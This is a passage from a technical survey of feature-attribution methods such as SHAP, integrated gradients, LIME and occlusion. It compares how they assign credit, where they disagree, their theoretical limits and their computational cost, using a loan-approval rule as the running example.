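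The biological case used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their summed activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and often keeps only one of several correlated genes. The conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores did, because a causal gene that the lasso had dropped could still get a nonzero score through its correlation with a gene the lasso had kept.

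The elastic net, a regression that spreads weight among correlated features, found about as many genes with interventional scores as the lasso did with conditional scores. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours. A scientist who wants correlated genes to share credit can therefore choose a model that does this and explain it with the simpler interventional scores.

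Credit for unused features can also help to detect bias. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths among 25,535 people, it still received substantial conditional scores because it correlated with features the model did use. If a lender removes a protected attribute, a high conditional score for it could reveal that other features are acting as proxies. But Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would take the score as proof that the model uses the attribute. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can look for proxies by measuring the correlations directly.

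The dispute continues. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that Shapley-value explanations generally fail to serve their purpose, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes newer value functions that account for correlation differently from the conditional one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional version the most common. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals for a global conditional measure but accepts that the interventional version is also defensible, because the two estimate different things.

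The interventional version is the better choice for a lender explaining a refusal, because an applicant should not be told that a contract affected the decision when the model did not use it.

### What the name "SHAP" guarantees

The scores in a SHAP explanation normally add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Two explanations can both be called SHAP but use different outputs, references or value functions. All three can change with the model class, even if the analyst keeps the default settings.

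For tree models, the current SHAP software uses the interventional version if the analyst supplies background data. Otherwise it uses path-dependent TreeSHAP. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, this method estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional version, even with very large datasets. For linear models, the SHAP documentation gives feature j's SHAP value as w_j(x_j − mean of x_j) if the analyst treats features as independent. It also describes an option that shares credit among correlated features.

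The units also differ. By default, the software gives scores in log-odds for an XGBoost classifier and in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. A log-odds score of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. A bar chart showing the two models' scores side by side would compare different quantities.

Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, can give different scores to networks that compute the same function, because it works through the network one step at a time. Suppose a lender requires three conditions and the network computes the product x₁x₂x₃. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, for an applicant who meets all three and a baseline of zero, Deep SHAP gives (¼, ¼, ½) if the network multiplies the first two conditions first, and (½, ¼, ¼) if it multiplies the last two first. Shapley values for the whole function give each condition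 ⅓.

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a reporting checklist to make such differences visible. Its ten items are:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed
3. the baseline or background data
4. the value function
5. the path or sampling method
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
7. the approximation error
8. the results of sanity checks
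9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case

Their one-paragraph example for a credit model specifies boosted trees with 14 features, the probability of default as the output, 1,000 reference samples from the training data and the interventional value function. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A reader can see from this that the scores are in units of probability and that some of the artificial applicants may be unrealistic.

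Under the checklist, analysts state their choices but need not justify them, so a lender could pick the baseline that gives the most convenient answer and still fill in every item. Sarpong and Commey also say that it is only a proposal. But its first five items are a good test of whether two sets of SHAP scores are comparable.

The loan regression and the loan tree pass that test if the analyst explains the raw output of each and uses all applicants as background data. The approved applicant's scores then differ between the two models by only 0.025 per feature. That gap comes from the models themselves, because the regression outputs 0.95 for this applicant and the tree outputs 1.

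## Several methods on one model: when they must agree and how often they do

On the loan tree, switching from SHAP to occlusion raises an approved applicant's income score from 0.075 to 1, a far bigger change than switching from the tree to the regression makes. For some models, though, the methods' definitions guarantee that they agree.

### Exact agreement on linear models

Ancona and colleagues prove that five methods give identical scores on any linear model f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, as long as the baseline is zero. The proof takes the methods one at a time:

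- *Gradient times input* multiplies the slope w_i by x_i.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the slope on the way from the baseline to the input. The slope is w_i everywhere, so the score is again w_i x_i.
- *LRP* and *DeepLIFT* differ from the gradient only in how they pass through nonlinear functions. A linear model has none, so both reduce to gradient times input.
- *Occlusion* sets x_i to zero, which lowers the output by w_i x_i.

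Shapley values with a zero baseline are also w_i x_i. If the baseline is the average input instead, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values all change to w_i(x_i − mean of x_i). Gradient times input and LRP have no adjustable baseline, so they stay at w_i x_i and no longer match the other four. Centring every feature on zero before training restores the agreement.

Interactions between features make full agreement impossible. Ancona and colleagues call a method *sensitive-n* if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. On a linear model, the five methods satisfy this for every n. The loan rule shows why no method can do so when features interact. For an approved applicant, removing income, debt or both lowers the output by 1. Scores that match the single removals must therefore be (1, 1), but scores that match the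 joint removal must add up to 1. No pair of scores can meet both conditions; occlusion meets the first and integrated gradients meets the second.

Curvature without interactions causes a milder problem. For the function x₁² + x₂², occlusion and integrated gradients from zero both give x₁² and x₂², but gradient times input gives 2x₁² and 2x₂².

Some real networks are close to linear. Ancona and colleagues tested this by removing 100 random sets of features from each input and comparing the change in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods were equivalent, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. On Inception V3, a large image network, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of the effect wrong.

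They also removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, starting with the pixels each method scored highest. Occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients did better. This is the same trade-off as in the loan rule, between removing features one at a time and removing them together.

### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) puts eight explanation methods into one framework, in which each method's scores are the coefficients of a small linear model fitted to altered copies of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether they fit the linear model to the original model's outputs or to its slopes.

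| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny random noise added | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | random noise added | slopes |
| C-LIME | random noise added | outputs |
| Gradient times input | all features scaled by a factor just below 1 | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | all features scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | random features set to zero, with more weight on copies near the input | outputs |
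| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | drop in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. For SmoothGrad, the fitted weights w minimise the average of ‖∇f(x + noise) − w‖². The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, so w is the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad's definition. For integrated gradients, the slope is with respect to the scaling factor, so the chain rule introduces a factor of x_i.

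DeepLIFT and LRP do not fit the framework. They can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, whereas a method that only approximates the function would give both networks the same scores.

On a linear model, the eight methods split into two groups. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which we can call slope methods, return the weights. The other five, which we can call contribution methods, return the weights times the input. They do so because the small linear model in a contribution method takes a switch or scaling factor as its input, where 0 means the feature is absent and 1 means it is fully present. Going from 0 to 1 therefore adds the feature's whole contribution, w_i x_i.

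Suppose the weights are (2, 1), the input is (1, 5) and the features have means of 0 and 5.

| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | change in output per unit |
| Weight × input | 2 | 5 | difference from an input of zero |
| Weight × (input − mean) | 2 | 0 | difference from the average input |

Three exact calculations on the same very simple model give different results for the importance of feature 2. It is half as important as feature 1 in one, two and a half times as important in another, and completely unimportant in the third.

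Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model whenever the model is linear. The slope methods do this for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion do it for yes-or-no features, where a slope makes no sense. They also show that switching features off can miss much of a continuous feature's effect. If a model outputs sin(wx) and wx is a multiple of π, the output is zero whether the feature is present or absent, so the feature seems to do nothing.

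The recommendation rests on the assumption that an explanation should recover the weights. Ancona and colleagues prefer contributions for most explanations, because slopes only describe small changes around the input. An applicant needs contributions to learn why a score is low, but slopes to learn what a slightly higher income would do.

### No free lunch

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation of this kind can be accurate everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. If an explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood of x, there is always another neighbourhood of x in which its worst error is at least d.

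The proof starts from the input where the explanation is most wrong. The error there must be at least d, because no linear model has a smaller worst-case error. The new neighbourhood is the set of points on the straight line from x to that input.

For the loan rule, d is 0.25 when measured as absolute error over the four kinds of applicant. Any linear model g satisfies g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 0, but the same sum for the rule is 1. The four absolute errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one is 0.25 or more.

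The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may extend far from x, so the result mostly restates that a linear formula cannot match a nonlinear function everywhere. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

Its practical consequence also applies to tests of explanations. Han and colleagues trained networks on life-expectancy data and on applications for home-equity credit. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, counting a small change as success. When they set those features to zero, the contribution methods did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. If a benchmark uses only one kind of alteration, that choice therefore largely determines which method wins.

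### What scores can reveal about a complex model

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot support such predictions for complex models. The family consists of all methods that satisfy both completeness, measured against the average output over the baseline data, and a form of linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model.

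The theorem is about what users can infer from methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Later papers sometimes misread it as showing that no method can be both.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with income near a particular applicant, and applies some rule to the scores to decide. Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of recognising each of the two behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

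specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than a coin flip. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours.

The proof uses a model that depends only on income. For such a model, any method that satisfies completeness and linearity must give income a score of f(x), the model's output for the applicant, minus the average output. Raising or lowering the output at very different incomes changes that average, so the score can be set to any value without changing the model near the applicant's income. A model whose output rises with income near the applicant can therefore get the same score as one whose output falls there.

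Two conditions are necessary. Some baseline data must lie outside the region of interest, and the class of models must be flexible enough to take almost any shape there. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear regressions are not.

The construction also undermines agreement between methods as evidence. Given the same baseline data, every complete and linear method assigns the misleading score to these models. Two such methods can give income the same score, and the user would still have to guess the effect of a raise.

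A worst-case theorem might not matter for the networks people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular, and tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and to find the features to which the output was sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method was clearly better than chance.

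Part of the failure comes from using a contribution method to infer a slope. If a model's output rises with income, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for it, even though a higher income would raise the output. Practitioners do read scores as slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

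The proposed alternative is to run the model on altered inputs and observe how its output changes. For ten features, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs detect a meaningful effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. Running a credit model that many times takes little compute.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set a weaker requirement. They consider all models of some class that give an applicant the same output, then keep only those that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this restriction reduces, by any amount, the number of combinations of outputs the models can produce on a random sample of other inputs.

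Many explanations fail even this test. Interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep tree can fit any finite sample with leaves so small that the explained applicant's scores stay the same. It becomes informative once the depth has a known limit. Gradients are informative for linear functions, but adding tiny wiggles to those functions makes the gradients uninformative. Limiting how quickly the slope can change helps, but explaining more applicants does not, as long as their number is finite.

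Günther and colleagues still accept explanations as a heuristic for debugging or exploring data. Their definition requires certainty, but a user might settle for a good guess. Even so, the result gives lenders a reason to state the tree's maximum depth along with the scores, which is easy to do.

### How often methods disagreed in 2022

The theorems don't establish how much the methods differ on ordinary models. Krishna and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure these differences, which they named the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

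They turned the interviews into six measures. Three are top-k overlap, the strict form of sign agreement and Spearman's correlation. The fourth counts the features that have the same rank in both top-k lists, and the fifth counts those that have the same rank and sign. The sixth is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Suppose one method ranks income first, then debt, savings and years in the job, and another swaps the first two and the last two. Four of the six pairs keep their order, so the sixth measure gives 0.67. The fourth gives 0 because no feature keeps its rank.

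The experiments covered four datasets:

| Data | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,937 criminal defendants | 7 | logistic regression, random forest, boosted trees, neural network |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | 20 | the same four |
| AG News, sentences from news articles | words | LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence |
| ImageNet and PASCAL VOC photographs | pixels or image regions | ResNet-18, an image network |

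They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on each model except the tree models. Tree models have no useful gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP were compared on those.

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad on every measure, and so did gradient times input with integrated gradients. The four pairings across these two groups, such as the gradient with integrated gradients, disagreed strongly. This is the split between slope and contribution methods that Han and colleagues derived. For the network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants, so one method's ranking partly reversed the other's.

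The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because German Credit has 20 features and COMPAS has seven, so the methods have more room to differ.

Agreement looked worse on the news data, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. But the gradient-based methods correlated well with one another, including across the split that was clear on the tabular data. LIME's correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

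For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image, and their rank correlation was 0.90, with 95% of the top features in common. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. A photograph usually has only a few marked regions, and having few features inflates agreement, so these figures do not show that LIME and KernelSHAP are more consistent than the gradient-based methods.

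Krishna and colleagues also suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model, because complex models are harder to approximate. Their evidence for this is thin, since it amounts to one comparison of two models on two small datasets. Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than for the logistic regression, and the random forest and boosted trees were about level. Comparisons with the text and image networks don't settle the question, because the data changed along with the model. A simple model doesn't guarantee agreement either, because the slope and contribution methods rank features differently even on a linear one. Some of the disagreement on the logistic regression therefore came from how the methods are defined.

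### How practitioners chose

Krishna and colleagues then showed another 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for predictions of the COMPAS network. The participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the examples to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is.

When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had faced such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two used a measure of faithfulness.

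The most worrying of these habits is choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition, because someone checking a model for unexpected behaviour would then discard the explanation that revealed it.

### Baselines as the main cause

Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison and also found disagreement, but they question what it means. They took one feature at a time and correlated its scores across all the defendants, instead of ranking the features within one prediction. By this measure, most methods apart from plain gradients were highly correlated. For example, these methods broadly agreed on which defendants had a high score for age, even where they disagreed on whether age outranked prior offences.

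Simulations gave similar results. Koenen and Wright generated data with twelve features whose true effects they knew, trained 200 networks, and correlated the methods' scores with those effects. With standardised features, most methods that estimate contributions gave scores close to the true effects and to one another. Gradient times input and LRP did worse than the others when the effects were nonlinear. Koenen and Wright conclude that differences in baselines are the main cause of disagreement.

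The simulations favour this conclusion because the target was always a sum of separate effects, without interactions. Changing the baseline then shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect a correlation. The loan rule does have an interaction, so changing the baseline also changes the pattern of scores. With a zero baseline, Shapley values give income a score of 0 both for an applicant with only a steady income and for one with only low debt. With all applicants as the baseline, those scores are 0.025 and −0.675.

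Another of their simulations shows that how well a method works can depend on the task. Only 10 of 20 features affected the target, and the task was to find those 10. Plain gradients, which had been useless for measuring contributions, separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to as many as 100 networks per dataset in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They, too, conclude that practitioners cannot expect different methods to give consistent explanations.

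They also found that a single method can give different results for the same prediction. On breast-cancer data with 30 features, they ran KernelSHAP ten times on each prediction and measured the distance between the results. With 25 samples, the default in the software they used, the average distance was about 83,000. With 50 samples it was 0.45, and with 125 it was 0.21. The distance was probably so large at 25 samples because a regression cannot determine 30 scores from 25 samples. The number of samples needed also varied between networks, so no single default was safe. Krishna and colleagues had avoided this problem by using far more samples, but someone who accepts the default settings could easily mistake noise for a conflict between methods.

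### Do methods that measure different things disagree?

One can object that much of this is not disagreement, because a weight and a contribution are different quantities, like a car's speed and the distance it has covered. For linear models the objection is right. A reader who knows the model's two weights, the input and the means can calculate all three pairs of scores, (2, 1), (2, 5) and (2, 0).

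The loan rule is a harder test. The table below gives the scores for income and debt, in that order, for an approved applicant and one who meets neither condition. The gradient-based scores are for the ReLU neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), unless the row names a tree.

| Method | Compared with | Approved | Fails both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nearby inputs | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient, on a tree | nearby inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
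| Gradient times input, LRP, occlusion | zero | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LIME | zero | from 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values | zero | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | an approved applicant | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Interventional SHAP, path-dependent TreeSHAP | all applicants | 0.075, 0.475 | −0.225, −0.225 |
| Saabas's method, tree that tests income first | all applicants | 0.05, 0.50 | −0.45, 0 |
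| Saabas's method, tree that tests debt first | all applicants | 0.10, 0.45 | 0, −0.45 |

The global importance scores for the same rule also favour debt, by a factor of 4.5 to 10.

Every number here is exact, so none of the differences come from noise. For the approved applicant, the methods that compare with zero give the two features equal importance, while those that compare with all applicants give debt 4.5 to 10 times as much importance as the other feature. The results depend more on the reference point than on the type of method. Shapley values appear in three rows, and in one they match integrated gradients from zero.

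The objection explains much of the table, but it fails where two methods have the same target. Integrated gradients and Shapley values from the same baseline both divide the same difference in output among the same features, yet they can divide it differently, as the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ showed. They give competing answers to the same question, even if the question doesn't determine which is right. Saabas's method attributes the same refusal to either income or debt, depending on the order of two tests, even though that order doesn't affect the decision. The conflict is clearer still when two runs of KernelSHAP disagree only because they used different random samples, since at least one of them must be wrong.

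The objection is also little help to someone who has to act on the result. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed did not expect the raw scores to match. They wanted to know which features mattered most, but each method answered a more specific question that the output did not state. A lender explaining a refusal has the same problem. For the applicant who fails both tests, the comparison with an approved applicant gives two equal reasons for the refusal, the comparison with zero gives none, and Saabas's method gives one. If the lender wants to tell the applicant what stood in the way of approval, the comparison with an approved applicant is the one to use, and the lender can choose it before running any software.

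## Scores, sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

An applicant who fails both of the lender's tests gets a Shapley value of −0.225 for income and −0.225 for debt. The applicant can't tell from these scores whether fixing one problem would be enough, because they concern the decision's distance from the average. The applicant can find that out from sufficient reasons and counterfactuals, which concern the decision itself.

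| Applicant | Shapley values (income, debt) | Sufficient reasons | Smallest changes that flip the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt: approved | 0.075, 0.475 | steady income and low debt together | lose the income, or take on debt |
| Steady income, high debt: refused | 0.025, −0.475 | high debt | lower the debt |
| No steady income, low debt: refused | −0.675, 0.225 | no steady income | get a steady income |
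| No steady income, high debt: refused | −0.225, −0.225 | no steady income; or high debt | get a steady income and lower the debt |

In the last row, each failure is a sufficient reason for rejection, but both must change for the applicant to be approved. The scores don't show this, and they can also make the income problem look smaller than it is. Income scores −0.225 here and −0.675 for the applicant whose only problem is income, although the income problem rules out approval in both cases.

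For the approved applicant, the sufficient reasons and the counterfactuals treat income and debt alike. Only the scores show that low debt is what sets this applicant apart from most others.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every counterfactual (a smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision), and a complete list of either determines the complete list of the other. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this result to Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. In the last row, each of the two conditions is a sufficient reason on its own, so a counterfactual must change both features. Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals therefore can't conflict if the lender lists them in full. But an applicant usually sees only one of each, and "your debt was too high" seems to contradict "change both".

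It also follows that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some smallest change. Such a feature is said to be relevant to the decision. A feature's Shapley value doesn't reliably show whether it is relevant. In the third row, low debt is irrelevant to the refusal but has a Shapley value of 0.225.

### When scores and reasons conflict

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) expect any sound score to be zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones. They show that Shapley values break both requirements, which they consider a fundamental flaw.

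One example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, which can be read as a rule for sending loan applications to a human reviewer. The output is 1 (review) if the applicant is new to the bank and shows exactly one of three warning signs, and 0 (no review) otherwise.

The only sufficient reason is the absence of all three signs. Being new is irrelevant, because nobody without a warning sign gets a review. Yet if all 16 combinations are equally likely, being new has the largest score:

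- With nothing known, the mean output is 3/16. Learning first that the applicant is new raises it to 3/8, a gain of 3/16.
- Learning it after one or two of the absent signs adds 1/4.
- Learning it after all three adds nothing, because the output is already certain.

Each of the four positions in the order is equally likely, so the score is (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 11/64, or about 0.17. The scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each absent sign.

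Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute score for at least one input. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. As a share of inputs, the figures are 10% and 0.16%.

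Few trained models resemble a random Boolean function, so the same two researchers examined published decision trees in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible inputs (20%). In a textbook tree for judging ripeness, this happened for 82 of 486 (17%). Every combination of symptoms counts equally here, however rare, so the rate among real patients could be quite different.

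One of the 151 inputs is a patient over five from a rural area who isn't vomiting and has no petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. The tree predicts the disease. Age together with either the area or the lack of vomiting guarantees that prediction, so the lack of petechiae is irrelevant. Yet the lack of petechiae has a score of −0.14, about three times the size of the scores for area and vomiting.

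A doctor might well want to see that −0.14. In this tree, petechiae guarantee a diagnosis of the disease, so their absence is evidence against it, and the tree predicted the disease despite that evidence. Similarly, being new to the bank made a review more likely, but there was no warning sign to trigger one.

The 2024 revision of *Explainability is Not a Game* gives an example in which the Shapley values are harder to defend. A model predicts how many activities a student takes up. It predicts one for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for other arts students and zero for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, honours status alone determines the prediction. Yet the Shapley value of honours status is exactly zero, while coming from an urban home gets 0.08 and studying science gets −0.5.

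Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel out. If it becomes known first, the mean prediction falls from 1.42 to 1. If it becomes known after the field of study, the mean rises from 0.5 to 1. The score is a correct average, but nearly anyone who read it would conclude that honours status didn't matter.

### Do the scores and reasons answer different questions?

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the natural objection that there is no reason to expect Shapley values and sufficient reasons to match, because Shapley values measure average influence and sufficient reasons measure logical relevance. They answer that they can't see how such scores could be interpreted without misleading people. They also quote early advocates of Shapley values, who promised that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of zero.

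That promise is ambiguous, because a feature can be irrelevant to every decision or only to this one. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that a feature gets zero if the model's output never depends on it. Being new to the bank doesn't meet that condition, because it matters for applicants with one warning sign. It can therefore get a nonzero score even when it is irrelevant to this decision. Most people who ask why they were refused are thinking of relevance to their own decision.

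The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence. It criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method before researchers have perfectly defined its target. This is a reasonable defence of exploratory work, but it helps SHAP less in this dispute, because SHAP's definition is precise and the problem is how people interpret the result.

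### Repairing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula and blame the value function. The replacement they favour in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) is

v(S) = 1 if the known values in S guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise

Researchers who study voting power use similar functions, because a group of voters either can carry a vote or cannot. With this function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the review example, each absent warning sign gets 1/3 and being new gets 0. In the student example, honours status gets the full score of 1.

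The repair has its own drawbacks. On the loan rule, the approved applicant gets ½ for each feature, because both conditions are necessary. The applicant who fails both tests also gets ½ for each, because either failure is enough. The repaired scores therefore can't distinguish these two situations. They are also never negative, so they don't show which features counted against the decision. The function is also all-or-nothing, so a set of values that fixes the decision for 99.9% of inputs counts for no more than the empty set.

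A full guarantee is hard to check on a complex model, so the tool nuSHAP lets the analyst look for exceptions only in a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its feature rankings with SHAP's on 50 predictions from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 from a set of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, with most weight on the first few.

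| Model | Datasets | Average overlap between nuSHAP and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 0.19 to 0.42 |
| Boosted trees | 3 | 0.05 to 0.43 |
| Convolutional network | 1 | 0.00 |

The paper concludes that there is essentially no correlation, but the decision-tree results don't fit that conclusion. The table also doesn't show that agreement depends on the model class, because the trees had only four and six features, which inflates overlap, while the network took 784 pixels as input.

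### Do high-scoring features change decisions?

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, used counterfactuals to test scores. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone can flip the decision, and sufficient to the extent that the decision holds when everything else changes. They applied both tests to the top features from LIME and SHAP on three datasets about income and credit.

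The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of the datasets, Adult-Income and German Credit, changing features outside the top three flipped decisions more easily than changing any of the top three. On hospital data with over 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature flipped more predictions than changing its first.

They also turned counterfactuals into importance scores. On the hospital data, the counterfactual method DiCE ranked triage measurements first, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, and SHAP ranked demographic features first, so an analyst could reach three quite different views of the same model. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) reports a milder disagreement on oil and gas prospect data, where ranking features by LIME or SHAP scores sometimes gave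 a different order from ranking them by necessity or sufficiency.

These results are expected given the loan rule. For the applicant who fails both tests, both features have negative scores and neither is necessary. So a lender shouldn't turn a list of top scores into advice without first rerunning the model on the suggested changes.

### What each explanation costs to compute

The choice between the three forms often depends on what a computer can calculate. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló and colleagues, 2020) compares model classes by how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. All features are yes-or-no.

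| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these values guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | easy | hard | hard |
| What is the fewest features one must change to flip the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| For what share of inputs with these values does the decision hold? | hard | easy | hard |

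A linear classifier makes the second question easy because each feature contributes to the score separately. In an example from Mothilal and colleagues, a model approves an applicant if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. An applicant with all three features equal to 1 scores 0.6, so the score can drop by at most 0.1 before the decision changes. If we fix only x₁, which has the largest weight, the other two features could lower the score by 0.2, which is too much. If we also fix x₂, x₃ could lower it by only 0.1, and the applicant would still be approved. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore x₁ and x₂ (or x₁ and x₃), and sorting the weights is enough to find it.

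In a tree, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no such ordering. Software can quickly shorten a path until no more conditions can be removed, but a different set of conditions might be shorter. Counting is easy in a tree because each leaf covers its own block of inputs, so software can calculate the size of each block and add them up. For a network, even the first question requires ruling out every combination of the free features.

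The last question is relevant to Shapley values because computing them requires the average output when only some features are known. For a yes-or-no output with all inputs equally likely, that average is the share described in the question. Shapley values are therefore easy to compute for trees and hard to compute for linear classifiers.

The hardness result is consistent with the one-line formula for linear models, w_j(x_j − mean of x_j), because the formula applies to the weighted sum and the hardness result applies to the decision after the threshold. The same distinction applies to ensembles. TreeSHAP is fast on a thousand trees because their output is a sum, so each feature's scores from the separate trees can be added. Scores can't be added this way when the trees decide by majority vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that ensembles of trees are strictly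 harder to explain than single trees, both on all four questions in the table and for SHAP.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends earlier intractability results to other value functions. For several kinds of neural network and for classifiers made of many trees, computing Shapley values exactly is intractable whether the value function is conditional, interventional or based on a single baseline. Switching to a simpler value function therefore doesn't make exact computation tractable in general.

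A question can also become harder when it concerns the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that, for a linear classifier, the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is easy to find, but the smallest set of features that determines the decision for every input is hard to find. People often call linear models transparent without saying whether they mean that single decisions are easy to explain or that the whole model is.

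Repaired scores can take even more computation. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also identify the relevant ones. For a certain family of Boolean circuits, identifying relevant features is hard even though ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute, so no repaired score is likely to be easy to compute there. The argument doesn't cover single decision trees, where relevance is easy to determine.

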